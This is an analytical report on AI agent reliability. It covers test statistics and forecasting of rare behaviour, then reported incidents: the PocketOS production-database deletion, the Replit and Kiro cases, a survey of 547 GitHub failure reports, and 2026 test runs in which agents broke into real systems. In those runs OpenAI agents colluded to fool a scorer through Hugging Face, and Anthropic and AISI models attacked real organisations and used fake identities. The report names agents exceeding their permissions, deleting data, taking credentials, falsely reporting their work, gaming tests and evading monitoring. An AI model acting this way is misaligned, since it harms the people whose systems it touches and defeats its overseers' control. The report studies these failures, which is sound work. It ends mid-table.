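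By the $3/n$ rule, a system would have to run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure to show that it meets the target. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a stricter requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. One copy of such a system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a first failure to 114 years, but one failure is too little evidence for a good estimate.

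Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could avoid such long tests by finding and repairing faults, then extrapolating from how quickly the software improves. Using data from six programs, they estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. They assumed that each repair would keep reducing the failure rate by the same factor, which fitted the data well.

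Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the rest appear less and less often. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, as further training of a model can, so engineers can't assume that the repaired program is at least as reliable as the old one.

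Systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from over a million years to 16 days. They didn't think this would help with flight control, where the software handles ten or more inputs every second.

In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Computers had become much faster and cheaper, so engineers could simulate far more operation. But the longer the test, the more its value depends on a realistic simulation and a correct program for checking the results. GenProg's scoring function gave perfect marks to deleted files, so a longer test would have repeated the same error.

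They still thought their basic argument held, but denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on the other evidence available. For ordinary software, that evidence can include a code review or a mathematical proof about the code. Nobody can yet review a model's weights in this way, so its developer has to rely more heavily on tests.

Few agents need to be as reliable as flight-control software. How reliable a system has to be depends on how much harm a failure would cause and on what people would do without the system. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where even a moderately dependable machine could reduce overall risk because human surgeons make mistakes fairly often. An agent that drafts replies for a person to check can be useful at a failure rate that would be unacceptable if it sent the replies itself.

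### Why real use differs from tests

The $3/n$ rule assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will meet in use. Suppose the owner of an online shop tests an agent on 30,000 past orders and sees no failures. The next year, the shop introduces gift cards. One order in 500 includes a partly used card, and the agent gets all of those orders wrong. The failure rate is now at least 1 in 500, or 20 times the limit the test seemed to establish. Running the same 30,000 orders again would not have revealed the problem.

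Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another. Nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and calculate from the results how reliable it would be in another. Such predictions are harder still for general-purpose models, because people use them for so many different tasks. The difference between how models perform in tests and what happens after release is often called the evaluation gap.

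Some of the gap comes from changes after the test, when companies rename database fields, update a tool or replace the documents that an agent consults. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence collected under those conditions. An accuracy score alone doesn't meet this standard. When the model, its instructions or its tools change, the evidence may no longer be valid, and the developer has to test the affected parts again.

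Rabanser and colleagues are more cautious about applying traditional reliability engineering to agents. They point out that an agent can reach the right result through unsafe steps, that it might encounter any web page or instruction, and that its surroundings keep changing. Researchers therefore can't yet agree on what counts as a failure or which conditions a test should represent. Both papers call for settling these definitions eventually, but Rabanser and colleagues would start measuring first. A company can probably write adequate definitions now for a narrow job such as refunds at one airline, but it's hard to see how anyone could describe in advance all the conditions facing an agent with access to the whole web.

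Some models can also recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently when they do.

### Forecasting failures that tests have not found

A pass-or-fail test discards useful information about how likely a model was to fail. A model that gives a harmless answer might have had almost no chance of giving a harmful one, or it might have had a 10% chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to predict failures that haven't occurred in testing.

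They first choose a behaviour and estimate, for each prompt in a test set, the probability that the model will show it. They can do this by sampling many answers to the same prompt or, for a specific answer, by reading the model's own probabilities. Most of the risk usually comes from a few prompts with unusually high probabilities. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds, the researchers found that it approximately follows the rule

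$$-\ln Q(n) = c\,n^{-k}$$

for large $n$. They estimate the constants $c$ and $k$ from the ten riskiest prompts in the test set and then calculate $Q$ for a much larger number of prompts.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1-in-10,000 chance. Then $-\ln Q$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so it shrinks by a third each time $n$ grows tenfold. At $n = 100{,}000$ it is 4.1, which means the worst of 100,000 prompts should produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time. A developer who had sampled one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would probably not have seen the behaviour.

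Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024. In one set of experiments, they forecast whether prompts would get a model to give instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. Across all test sizes, it was that close in 72% of cases. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by several orders of magnitude. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

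Those experiments concern deliberate misuse, but another is closer to an accident. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an ordinary role, such as a sales or medical assistant, and various personalities. They then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option involved gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were wrong by an average of 5 percentage points. In the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test set had made that choice more likely than not, the average error was 14 points, a modest improvement on the simpler method's 18. A model's answers to such questions may also differ from what it would do as an agent.

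Even if no single prompt is especially risky, small probabilities add up. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output on each request has a 63% chance of producing at least one over a million requests. Jones and colleagues can also forecast this total risk.

The method needs far fewer prompts than the $3/n$ rule, but it assumes that the pattern among the riskiest test prompts holds for untried prompts. The researchers checked this for deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test, whereas popular models receive billions of requests a day. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source. The method would also miss the gift cards in the online shop, because nothing in the test set resembled them. For agents, estimating one small probability also requires running a long task many times.

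Developers can also search for prompts that cause a failure, as researchers did with adversarial pictures. Such a search can find failures too rare to matter and miss common ones if it covers the wrong prompts. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their forecasts to live requests after release, which would bring test conditions closer to real ones. A steady rise in the highest observed probability of a behaviour could then serve as a warning before the behaviour appears.

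After release, operators can also count actual failures, but they need to know how much work the system did in the same period, because ten reported failures could come from a thousand tasks or ten million. Pan and colleagues point out that incident records rarely include the amount of work done.

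## How a wrong output damages software systems

The damage from a wrong output depends largely on the software connected to the model. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car-rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. The model produced only a few lines of text, and ordinary programs carried out the deletion.

### From text to a changed system

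The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a company that rents out servers and storage. Programs can control that storage through Railway's API, an interface that accepts commands over the internet. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published the agent's command the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Without its formatting, it comes to this:

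```
send to:      Railway's API
credential:   [token]
command:      volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")
```

A volume is a unit of storage, much like a hard disk. A token here is a long string that programs use as a password, not a piece of a word.

A command like this passes through several programs before it changes anything:

1. The model outputs the text of the command. At this point it is as harmless as the same command printed in a textbook.
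2. Cursor recognises the text as a tool call. Depending on its settings, it runs the command at once, asks the user to approve it, or refuses.
3. The user's computer runs the command with the permissions of whatever account the agent works under. If that is a developer's own account, the agent can usually read every file the developer can read, including files that contain tokens.
4. Railway's servers receive the request and check that the token is valid and covers this action.
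5. The servers delete the volume and send back a short reply, which the agent reads as its next input.

Railway checks only whether a request is authorized. A valid token shows that the sender had access to the token, but not whether the sender was a person, a script or an agent, or whether the deletion made sense. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's public account of the accident, Abdelwahab explains that the API treated the request just like one from a deployment script.

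The agent's instructions told it not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. A model processes such a rule as more input text, which makes a forbidden command less probable but not impossible. A permission check, by contrast, is ordinary code that returns the same result for the same request. Crane calls system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model, advisory rather than enforcing.

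### What sets the size of the damage

An agent's permissions limit the damage a wrong output can do. Suppose an online shop uses an agent for customer service. If the agent can only read orders, it can give wrong answers or reveal private details. If it can also issue refunds, it can lose the shop's money, and if it has full access to the database, it can delete every order.

Owners often don't know how broad those permissions are, because an agent can also gain the access of any password or token it finds, including those nobody meant to give it. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a user who asked Claude Code to investigate an authorisation error. The agent searched the user's computer for credentials, took secrets from a configuration file and put them into a web request.

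Reversibility matters as much as breadth. Let $d$ be the time until somebody notices a mistake and $w$ the time for which it can still be undone. The damage is temporary if

$$d < w$$

$w$ was 48 hours when a customer deleted a volume on Railway's website, but zero when a program did so through the API. Crane says he alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, early enough to have cancelled the deletion if it had been made on the website. For some actions, such as revealing a password to a stranger, $w$ is always zero because the action can't be undone.

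The faster an agent works, the more mistakes it can make before anyone notices. An agent that issues a wrong refund every ten seconds will have issued 60 by the time a person notices ten minutes later. A clerk who needs five minutes for each refund would have issued two. For a single deletion, speed matters only because it leaves no time for anyone to stop it.

Damage that builds up slowly can also be expensive if nobody notices it. In another case from Al Hasan and Biswas, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud storage for a 35-megabyte test dataset, and the agent chose a database that cost $375 a month. The developer noticed six months later, when the bill had reached $2,400 for storage that should have cost about $30.

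The last property is how well a company separates its test systems from its live ones. Developers test changes in a staging environment, which is a copy of the system, before they apply them to production, the version that customers use. A wrong deletion in staging may take an afternoon to repair. But this protection works only if the credentials that an agent can find in staging don't also give access to production.

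### The PocketOS deletion, step by step

Most of what is known about the sequence of events comes from Crane, who was angry with both Cursor and Railway and wrote while his company was still in trouble. According to him, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when some login details did not match what a service expected (a credential mismatch). The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, when it could have stopped and asked.

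The agent needed a token for this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses where customers reach its services. The token also allowed its holder to delete storage. The agent sent one request, and Railway's API did not require confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

The volume held the production database. Deleting the volume also deleted Railway's backups of it, as the company's documentation stated: "wiping a volume deletes all backups." The newest other copy PocketOS could find was three months old.

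This happened on a Friday afternoon. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of the newest customers no longer had an account in the restored database, but the payment system was still billing them.

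The agent read files, used a token and called an API, as coding agents routinely do. No security barrier failed, because the token was valid and its permissions covered the deletion. The agent's mistake was to act on something it hadn't checked, which was the most common cause of the failed runs that Zhao, Li and colleagues studied.

Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains how an agent working in staging came to delete a production volume. Staging and production may have shared the volume, which would be a weakness in PocketOS's setup. Or the agent may have used the wrong volume's identifier, which would be another error by the agent.

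### What came back, and where the accounts conflict

Railway recovered the last three months of data, which Crane had described as gone in a post that millions of people saw. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April message announcing the recovery and describes it as apparently complete. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports the same from both companies. Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months. That matches the situation on the first weekend, but the later statements by both companies are better evidence of the outcome.

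Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both say the recovery took 30 minutes, counting from when the two men made contact. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. It's unclear why contact took so long. In his post, Crane quotes a public reply from Cooper to his first messages, but later complains that Cooper had not responded publicly.

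They also disagree about the backups. Crane concluded from the documentation and his screen that Railway kept them on the same volume as the data, so that one deletion destroyed both. Abdelwahab writes that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Some copy clearly survived, since the data came back. But Crane didn't know about it on Saturday morning, so it was no help to him while people were waiting for their cars.

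Crane claims that every Railway token can be used to do anything. Abdelwahab replies that customers could choose between tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that PocketOS had one with account-wide access. He admits that Railway's design did not make the choice obvious. A writer for The Daily WTF, a website about software blunders, tried creating a token and found that even the narrowest kind allowed any action within its environment.

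Railway's tokens could be limited to one environment, such as staging or production, but not to particular actions. A token for staging alone would have prevented this deletion. But PocketOS needed the token to manage web addresses, presumably those of its live services. A production token would still have had permission to delete production data, so choosing a narrower token might have made no difference.

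### Why the "confession" is not evidence of the cause

Crane later asked the agent why it had made the deletion. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle I was given", a phrase Live Science used in its headline. Crane presents this answer as the agent's own account of its actions.

The model produced this answer as it produces any output, by continuing the preceding text. That text contained the rules, the command, the result, and a question from a user whose data had just disappeared. An apology that lists the broken rules is a very likely continuation, whatever happened inside the model when it wrote the command. The Daily WTF makes this argument and adds that a language model cannot explain its reasoning at all. The argument doesn't need that stronger claim, because even if the model's account were accurate,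 Crane could not distinguish it from a plausible invention.

Crane confirms that the rules the agent listed match Cursor's published instructions and his own project's, and the command itself is not in dispute. The answer is therefore a reasonable summary of what was in the agent's input. However, "I guessed" is a claim about the process that led to the command, and these checks do not confirm it.

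Researchers could test that claim by giving the same model the same files, instructions and error message many times, with and without a note that the volume holds production data. If the agent deletes the volume much less often with the note, a mistaken belief about staging probably played a part. If it deletes the volume just as often, the reason given in the confession was wrong. Gurnee and colleagues used the same logic in their "spider" and "ant" experiment. Crane's post does not report such a test.

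Agents also make false statements about what they have done. In one case from Al Hasan and Biswas's collection, a developer told an agent not to modify any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, then falsely claimed to have reversed the change. The developer could discover this by opening the file, but developers cannot check an agent's reasons the same way.

A model's admission of error does not make the next accident less likely. It does not change the model's weights, and a new session will not include it unless somebody adds it to the instructions.

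### Replit and Kiro

Replit's coding agent had caused a similar accident in July 2025. According to Al Hasan and Biswas's summary, the agent ran unauthorised commands and deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. It also apologised, and Fortune quoted "catastrophic failure on my part" in its headline. The freeze evidently had not removed the agent's technical ability to delete the database.

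A December 2025 interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage, is harder to judge. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that it lasted 13 hours and affected a system that customers use. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

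Amazon replied by blaming user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of the company's 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action. In this case, the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

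The two accounts are more compatible than they seem, because the Financial Times describes what the agent did and Amazon describes why it had permission to do it. In its statement, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment or say how long the disruption lasted. It does make clear that the damage was small, which is easy to miss in headlines about an AWS outage. Both sources have weaknesses, since the newspaper relied on unnamed people and Amazon sells both Kiro and the cloud service.

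Kiro and the PocketOS agent both deleted things when they were supposed to fix a problem. Deletion is often sensible in a test environment, where developers regularly delete a broken copy and build a new one. The agents may have applied the same practice to systems where it was disastrous. This is a guess, but it would explain why a command can look ordinary and still wipe out a company's records.

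### 547 failures reported on GitHub

Three famous accidents can't show what usually goes wrong. Al Hasan and Biswas collected problems that users had reported on GitHub, a website where developers store code and discuss faults. They started with 16,586 reports, called issues, about 13 AI coding tools and models. A vote among three language models narrowed these to 789 that seemed to describe a safety failure. People then read the 789 and confirmed 547.

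The researchers counted only unintended harm during ordinary work, not attacks. They sorted the failures into categories and allowed each incident to belong to several. These were the largest:

| Type of failure | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Ignoring an explicit instruction or limit | 221 |
| Deleting data, code or system files without permission | 134 |
| Getting around access controls | 100 |
| Losing track of earlier instructions or of the project's state | 89 |
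| Claiming to have done something without evidence of doing it | 86 |
| Inventing evidence, such as a fake test log | 53 |

Two people independently classified small samples of the issues, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with the first author's, so the categories are clear enough to apply consistently. The study's labels for the causes of each failure are less trustworthy. It attributes 244 incidents to agents giving an instruction too little priority, for example, but public issues rarely include a record of what happened inside the agent. The paper sometimes supports its causes with agents' own admissions, such as one that it had been "taking shortcuts", but these admissions have the same weakness as the PocketOS confession.

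Al Hasan and Biswas rated 176 incidents as high severity and 150 as critical, which together make up almost 60% of the total. The critical rating covers immediate and irreversible harm, and their examples are 3,000 lines of deleted code and the $2,400 cloud bill. Such losses can hurt a developer or a small firm, but they are much less serious than a power cut. Users reported data loss in 170 incidents, security breaches in 101 and financial loss in 48.

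More than 65% of the incidents occurred while an agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring software. These incidents were also somewhat more severe than others, with 65% of the bug-fixing incidents and 68% of the set-up incidents rated high or critical. These figures imply that a little under half of the incidents in all other tasks were rated that severe. This fits the idea that agents do more damage when their work involves changing a system, but developers may also use agents mostly for these tasks.

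The paper's data can't establish its claim that the risk of catastrophic failure rises directly with an agent's autonomy. The researchers explain in their limitations section that they collected failures, not a sample of everything agents did, so they cannot calculate how often any kind of task goes wrong. The 547 incidents are 3.3% of the issues they searched, which is not the rate at which agents fail.

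Self-reporting also distorts the severity figures. Suppose an agent causes 1,000 severe failures and 10,000 minor ones. Users report 10% of the severe failures but only 0.5% of the minor ones, because few people report small annoyances. The website then shows 100 severe failures and 50 minor ones, so two thirds of the reported failures are severe, compared with one in eleven of all failures.

The numbers could also be too low, because companies often deal with accidents privately and users can't report damage they haven't noticed. The sample relies heavily on Claude Code, which the researchers attribute to its popularity and busy issue tracker. Every GitHub issue that the paper describes individually comes from that tracker, so the study can't show whether Claude Code is more or less dangerous than its competitors. The number of failure labels roughly doubled between June and July 2025, but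 nobody can tell whether the agents had become less safe without knowing how many people were using the tools.

The study does show that the PocketOS deletion had precedents. Users had already reported many agents that ignored explicit limits, deleted things without permission or searched for credentials they had not been given. Researchers had paid little attention to this behaviour. None of the 185 papers that Al Hasan and Biswas reviewed dealt with unauthorised deletion. Six dealt with agents inventing the names of software packages, which appeared in only one of the 547 incidents. The papers and incidents are not directly comparable, but the contrast is large.

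### Was it the model, the infrastructure or the owner?

Those involved in these accidents each put most of the blame on someone else. Crane blames Cursor and Railway. In Leib's article, Cooper blames a "rogue customer AI" with a full-permission token, though he also says an old part of the API lacked the 48-hour delay. Amazon blames a user's access settings. The Daily WTF says PocketOS shares the blame because it left a powerful token in a readable file, relied on one company for both its data and its backups, and did not supervise the agent.

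Several of these explanations can be true at once, because the loss of the PocketOS data had several necessary causes. The data would not have disappeared if the agent had asked first, if the token had been out of the agent's reach, if the token had been unable to delete storage, or if the API had delayed the deletion.

Amazon argues that the same thing could happen "with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". Overly broad permissions do make that possible, but an AI agent may be more likely to take the wrong action. Suppose an engineer with an overly broad role would wrongly delete an environment once in 100,000 tasks, and an agent with the same role would do it once in 1,000. The agent would be 100 times as likely to cause the accident on a given task, even though the misconfiguration is the same. No public data show the real rates for Kiro or Amazon's engineers, so Amazon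 can't show that the AI made no difference just by showing that the role was misconfigured.

The case against the model also has limits. Crane stresses that he used the most expensive model available and gave it explicit safety rules, but these precautions could not rule out a destructive command. A few hundred successful sessions cannot show that an agent will never issue one, and a rule in a prompt only changes the probability. An owner who gives an agent access to production accepts some chance of such a command, whether or not anyone has estimated it.

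Cursor's share of the responsibility is harder to assess. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, which describes guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production systems. The Daily WTF replies that for other companies' tools, Cursor promises only to ask for human approval, which users can switch off, and it assumes PocketOS had done so. Crane doesn't say whether anyone approved the command or had allowed such commands in advance. The agent sent its request from the command line, not through the connector that Railway offers for AI tools, so Cursor's rule for other companies' tools may not apply. Crane also reports that a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in December 2025, after an agent deleted files despite an instruction to stop. If so, users' choices were not the only reason Cursor's safeguards failed.

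Al Hasan and Biswas tried to divide responsibility more systematically. They examined 15 incidents closely and traced nine to the model and six to the scaffolding, the software around it that gives it tools and permissions. With so few cases, the true share due to models could be between about 32% and 84%. The sample also came only from the three most common causes on their list. It excluded faulty use of tools and interfaces, which fell two incidents short of the top three. They associate that cause more with the scaffolding, so the sample may exaggerate the model's part. They call the result preliminary.

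The systems around a model are easier to fix than the model itself. PocketOS could not have repaired Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody could have proved from its weights that it would never delete a production volume. But moving a token out of a readable file would have taken PocketOS a few minutes, and Railway changed its API within days of the accident to delay deletions by 48 hours. Such changes limit the damage from mistakes by any model or person.

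## Accidents during training and testing

PocketOS lost its database to a released product, but models can also do damage before release. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a British government institute reported that models had broken into real computer systems, or tried to, during training or tests.

### Why an unreleased model can do damage

A model that only answers exam questions is unlikely to hurt anyone during a test. But developers now also train and test models as agents, which need a computer to work on. To test whether an agent can repair a program, for example, developers have to let it run commands and often install other software. They therefore put the agent in a sandbox, a test environment that should have no connection to real systems.

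A sandbox has to contain the agent in every test, and developers run many tests. In one set of experiments in July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. Even if each of 30,000 agents had only a one-in-10,000 chance of escaping, at least one probably would. If an agent escapes during training and scores higher as a result, which is a form of reward hacking, training also makes similar behaviour more likely.

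Testers also often switch off safeguards to find out the most a model can do. Companies usually release a model with classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and actions, but a blocked model can look less capable than it is. With the classifiers off, only the sandbox and the model's own training protect other people's computers. The sandbox can fail because the testers don't yet know how capable the model is, or because they set up the sandbox wrongly.

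### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where researchers share models and datasets. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym and were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Each of the test's 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, and the instructions rule out any other method.

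Many of the tasks may have been impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that in 30–40% of them, the specified flaw can't be used to retrieve the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. This may be partly because agents with unsolved tasks ran for longer.

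On 8 July, agents gained access to the internet and began leaving messages for each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, with its classifiers switched off.

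According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to a group of machines, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also copied some private test data to a public page. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reports that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models and datasets. The company lost confidential data and had to replace stolen credentials, but nobody has reported lasting damage to its users.

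### What the agents were after

Accounts of the agents' aim differ. Fortune (2026) reported that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, and OpenAI also names looking up solutions as a primary cause. But Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. The agents had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the flag. They were searching Hugging Face's data for information on how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

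OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. An agent could have submitted the calculated flag and received full marks, so it did not need the attack even to cheat.

The explanation by Wijk and colleagues is better supported. They compared the messages with about 1,300 transcripts, which record individual agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote beforehand. OpenAI agrees in its own summary that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag. The two explanations also overlap, since agents had looked for ready-made solutions earlier.

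Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own results but might help the others, which is hard to explain if each agent was pursuing only its own score. OpenAI suspects that the unauthorised cooperation carried over from training in which agents work as a team.

The incident gives some support to the argument that agents will seek control as a means to other goals. OpenAI describes agents that set aside their own tasks and gathered passwords and access because these might be useful to the group. Their goal was still to pass a test, and the published reasoning contains no plan that extends beyond it. But hundreds of agents pursued the wrong goal together for days, which looks very different from the erratic failures that Hägele and colleagues expected. (They did make an exception for cases in which developers reward the wrong thing.)

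Many agents also recognised that they were going too far. One wrote that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope" and carried on. Another stopped because it had no permission to attack Hugging Face, then continued when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused, including one that wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. The agents' statements are better evidence than the PocketOS agent's confession because they were written before the agents acted, although written reasoning may not reflect what produces an action.

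The investigation had limits. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days, on dates and questions agreed with the company, which could also remove confidential information from their report. They could not run the research model. The transcripts were so long that they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of them, and they warn that it may have described the agents too charitably. At least 7% of the transcripts also contained small falsified entries that agents had made as experiments. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but the break-in is well established because Hugging Face discovered it independently.

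### Eight days from intrusion to detection

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It locked the remaining agents out on 13 July, reported the intrusion to law enforcement and announced it publicly on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI's security system raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the first break-in and six days after Hugging Face ended it. The alert concerned only what agents were doing inside OpenAI's own network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster the same day. Investigators connected the two events on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

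The attack had faded before Hugging Face locked the agents out. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but OpenAI's response to the attack was not the cause, since the company didn't know about the attack for another week.

OpenAI had received warnings much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some and failed to act on others, and OpenAI's own chronology bears this out:

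- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, and they advised that stopping it was not necessary.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail. Investigators found that agents had taken control of it, repaired the weaknesses they knew about, and let the tests resume on 7 July.

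The people leading the July investigation did not realise that agents had been communicating, or why this mattered. Agents got out again the day after the tests resumed.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which checks models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next accident, because OpenAI had improved it using what it learned from this one.

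### Anthropic's three cases

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

The task in all six runs was to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a flag. Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers, supplied the test environments. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation with no internet access. But the environments did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, so the models did not have to break out of them to get online.

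In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic considers this the most serious harm of the three cases.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python software. The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's automatic checks removed it, and it ran on 15 real systems. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems.

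An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The earliest incidents dated from April, but neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. Anthropic had not noticed either. Only six of the 141,006 runs involved such incidents, so someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding one.

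Anthropic considers these incidents closer to failures of test set-up and operation than to failures of the models' alignment. This explanation fits the research model, which stopped by itself when it concluded that its target was real. It fits Mythos 5 less well. That model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computer's clock showed 2026. The explanation fits Opus 4.7 worst, because that model recognised in all four runs that the system was real but never stopped for that reason.

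Only the newest of the three models stopped, and Anthropic cautiously suggests that more advanced models may respond better. Three different tasks are too few to show a trend, and a later result from another developer's models was the opposite. In September, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

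### Ten runs out of 122 at the AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar accident. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into a simulated network and find protected data. In ten of those runs, agents acted against real people and organisations a total of 19 times.

The agents exceeded the limits of their task but did not escape from a sandbox, because the testers had given them internet access to download tools. The testers had also switched the classifiers off. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who approves changes, to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says several cases came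 close to causing it.

AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed for the test itself.

Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns, with good reason, against treating ten out of 122, or 8.2%, as the failure rate of released products. At that rate, a company whose agents did 1,000 office tasks a day would see about 82 unauthorised actions against outsiders every day.

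The first is that the task itself was to break into something. It was hard, the usual filters were off, and a mistake in the instructions sometimes made it seem that no permitted solution existed. Few customers use a model under such conditions. (The mistake isn't a complete explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.)

The total also depends on which models AISI tested. Nine of the ten runs came from Mythos 5, which was tested 43 times, and one came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was tested 35 times. The other five models had no such runs in a combined 44 attempts. If AISI had used Mythos 5 for all 122 attempts, the same rate would have produced about 26 such runs.

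The runs were also not independent, so one bad run could cause others. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

The rate depends heavily on the conditions. Anthropic's review found six runs in 141,006, or about 0.004%, which is nearly 2,000 times lower than AISI's figure, although Mythos 5 was involved in both. Neither figure is a failure rate for products. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, so its result is not evidence that released models are safe.

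### Cases at Google, Meta and elsewhere

The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists further cases up to 23 October, and The Indian Express reports on the incidents in India.

| Case | Assigned task | Boundary crossed | Actual harm | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
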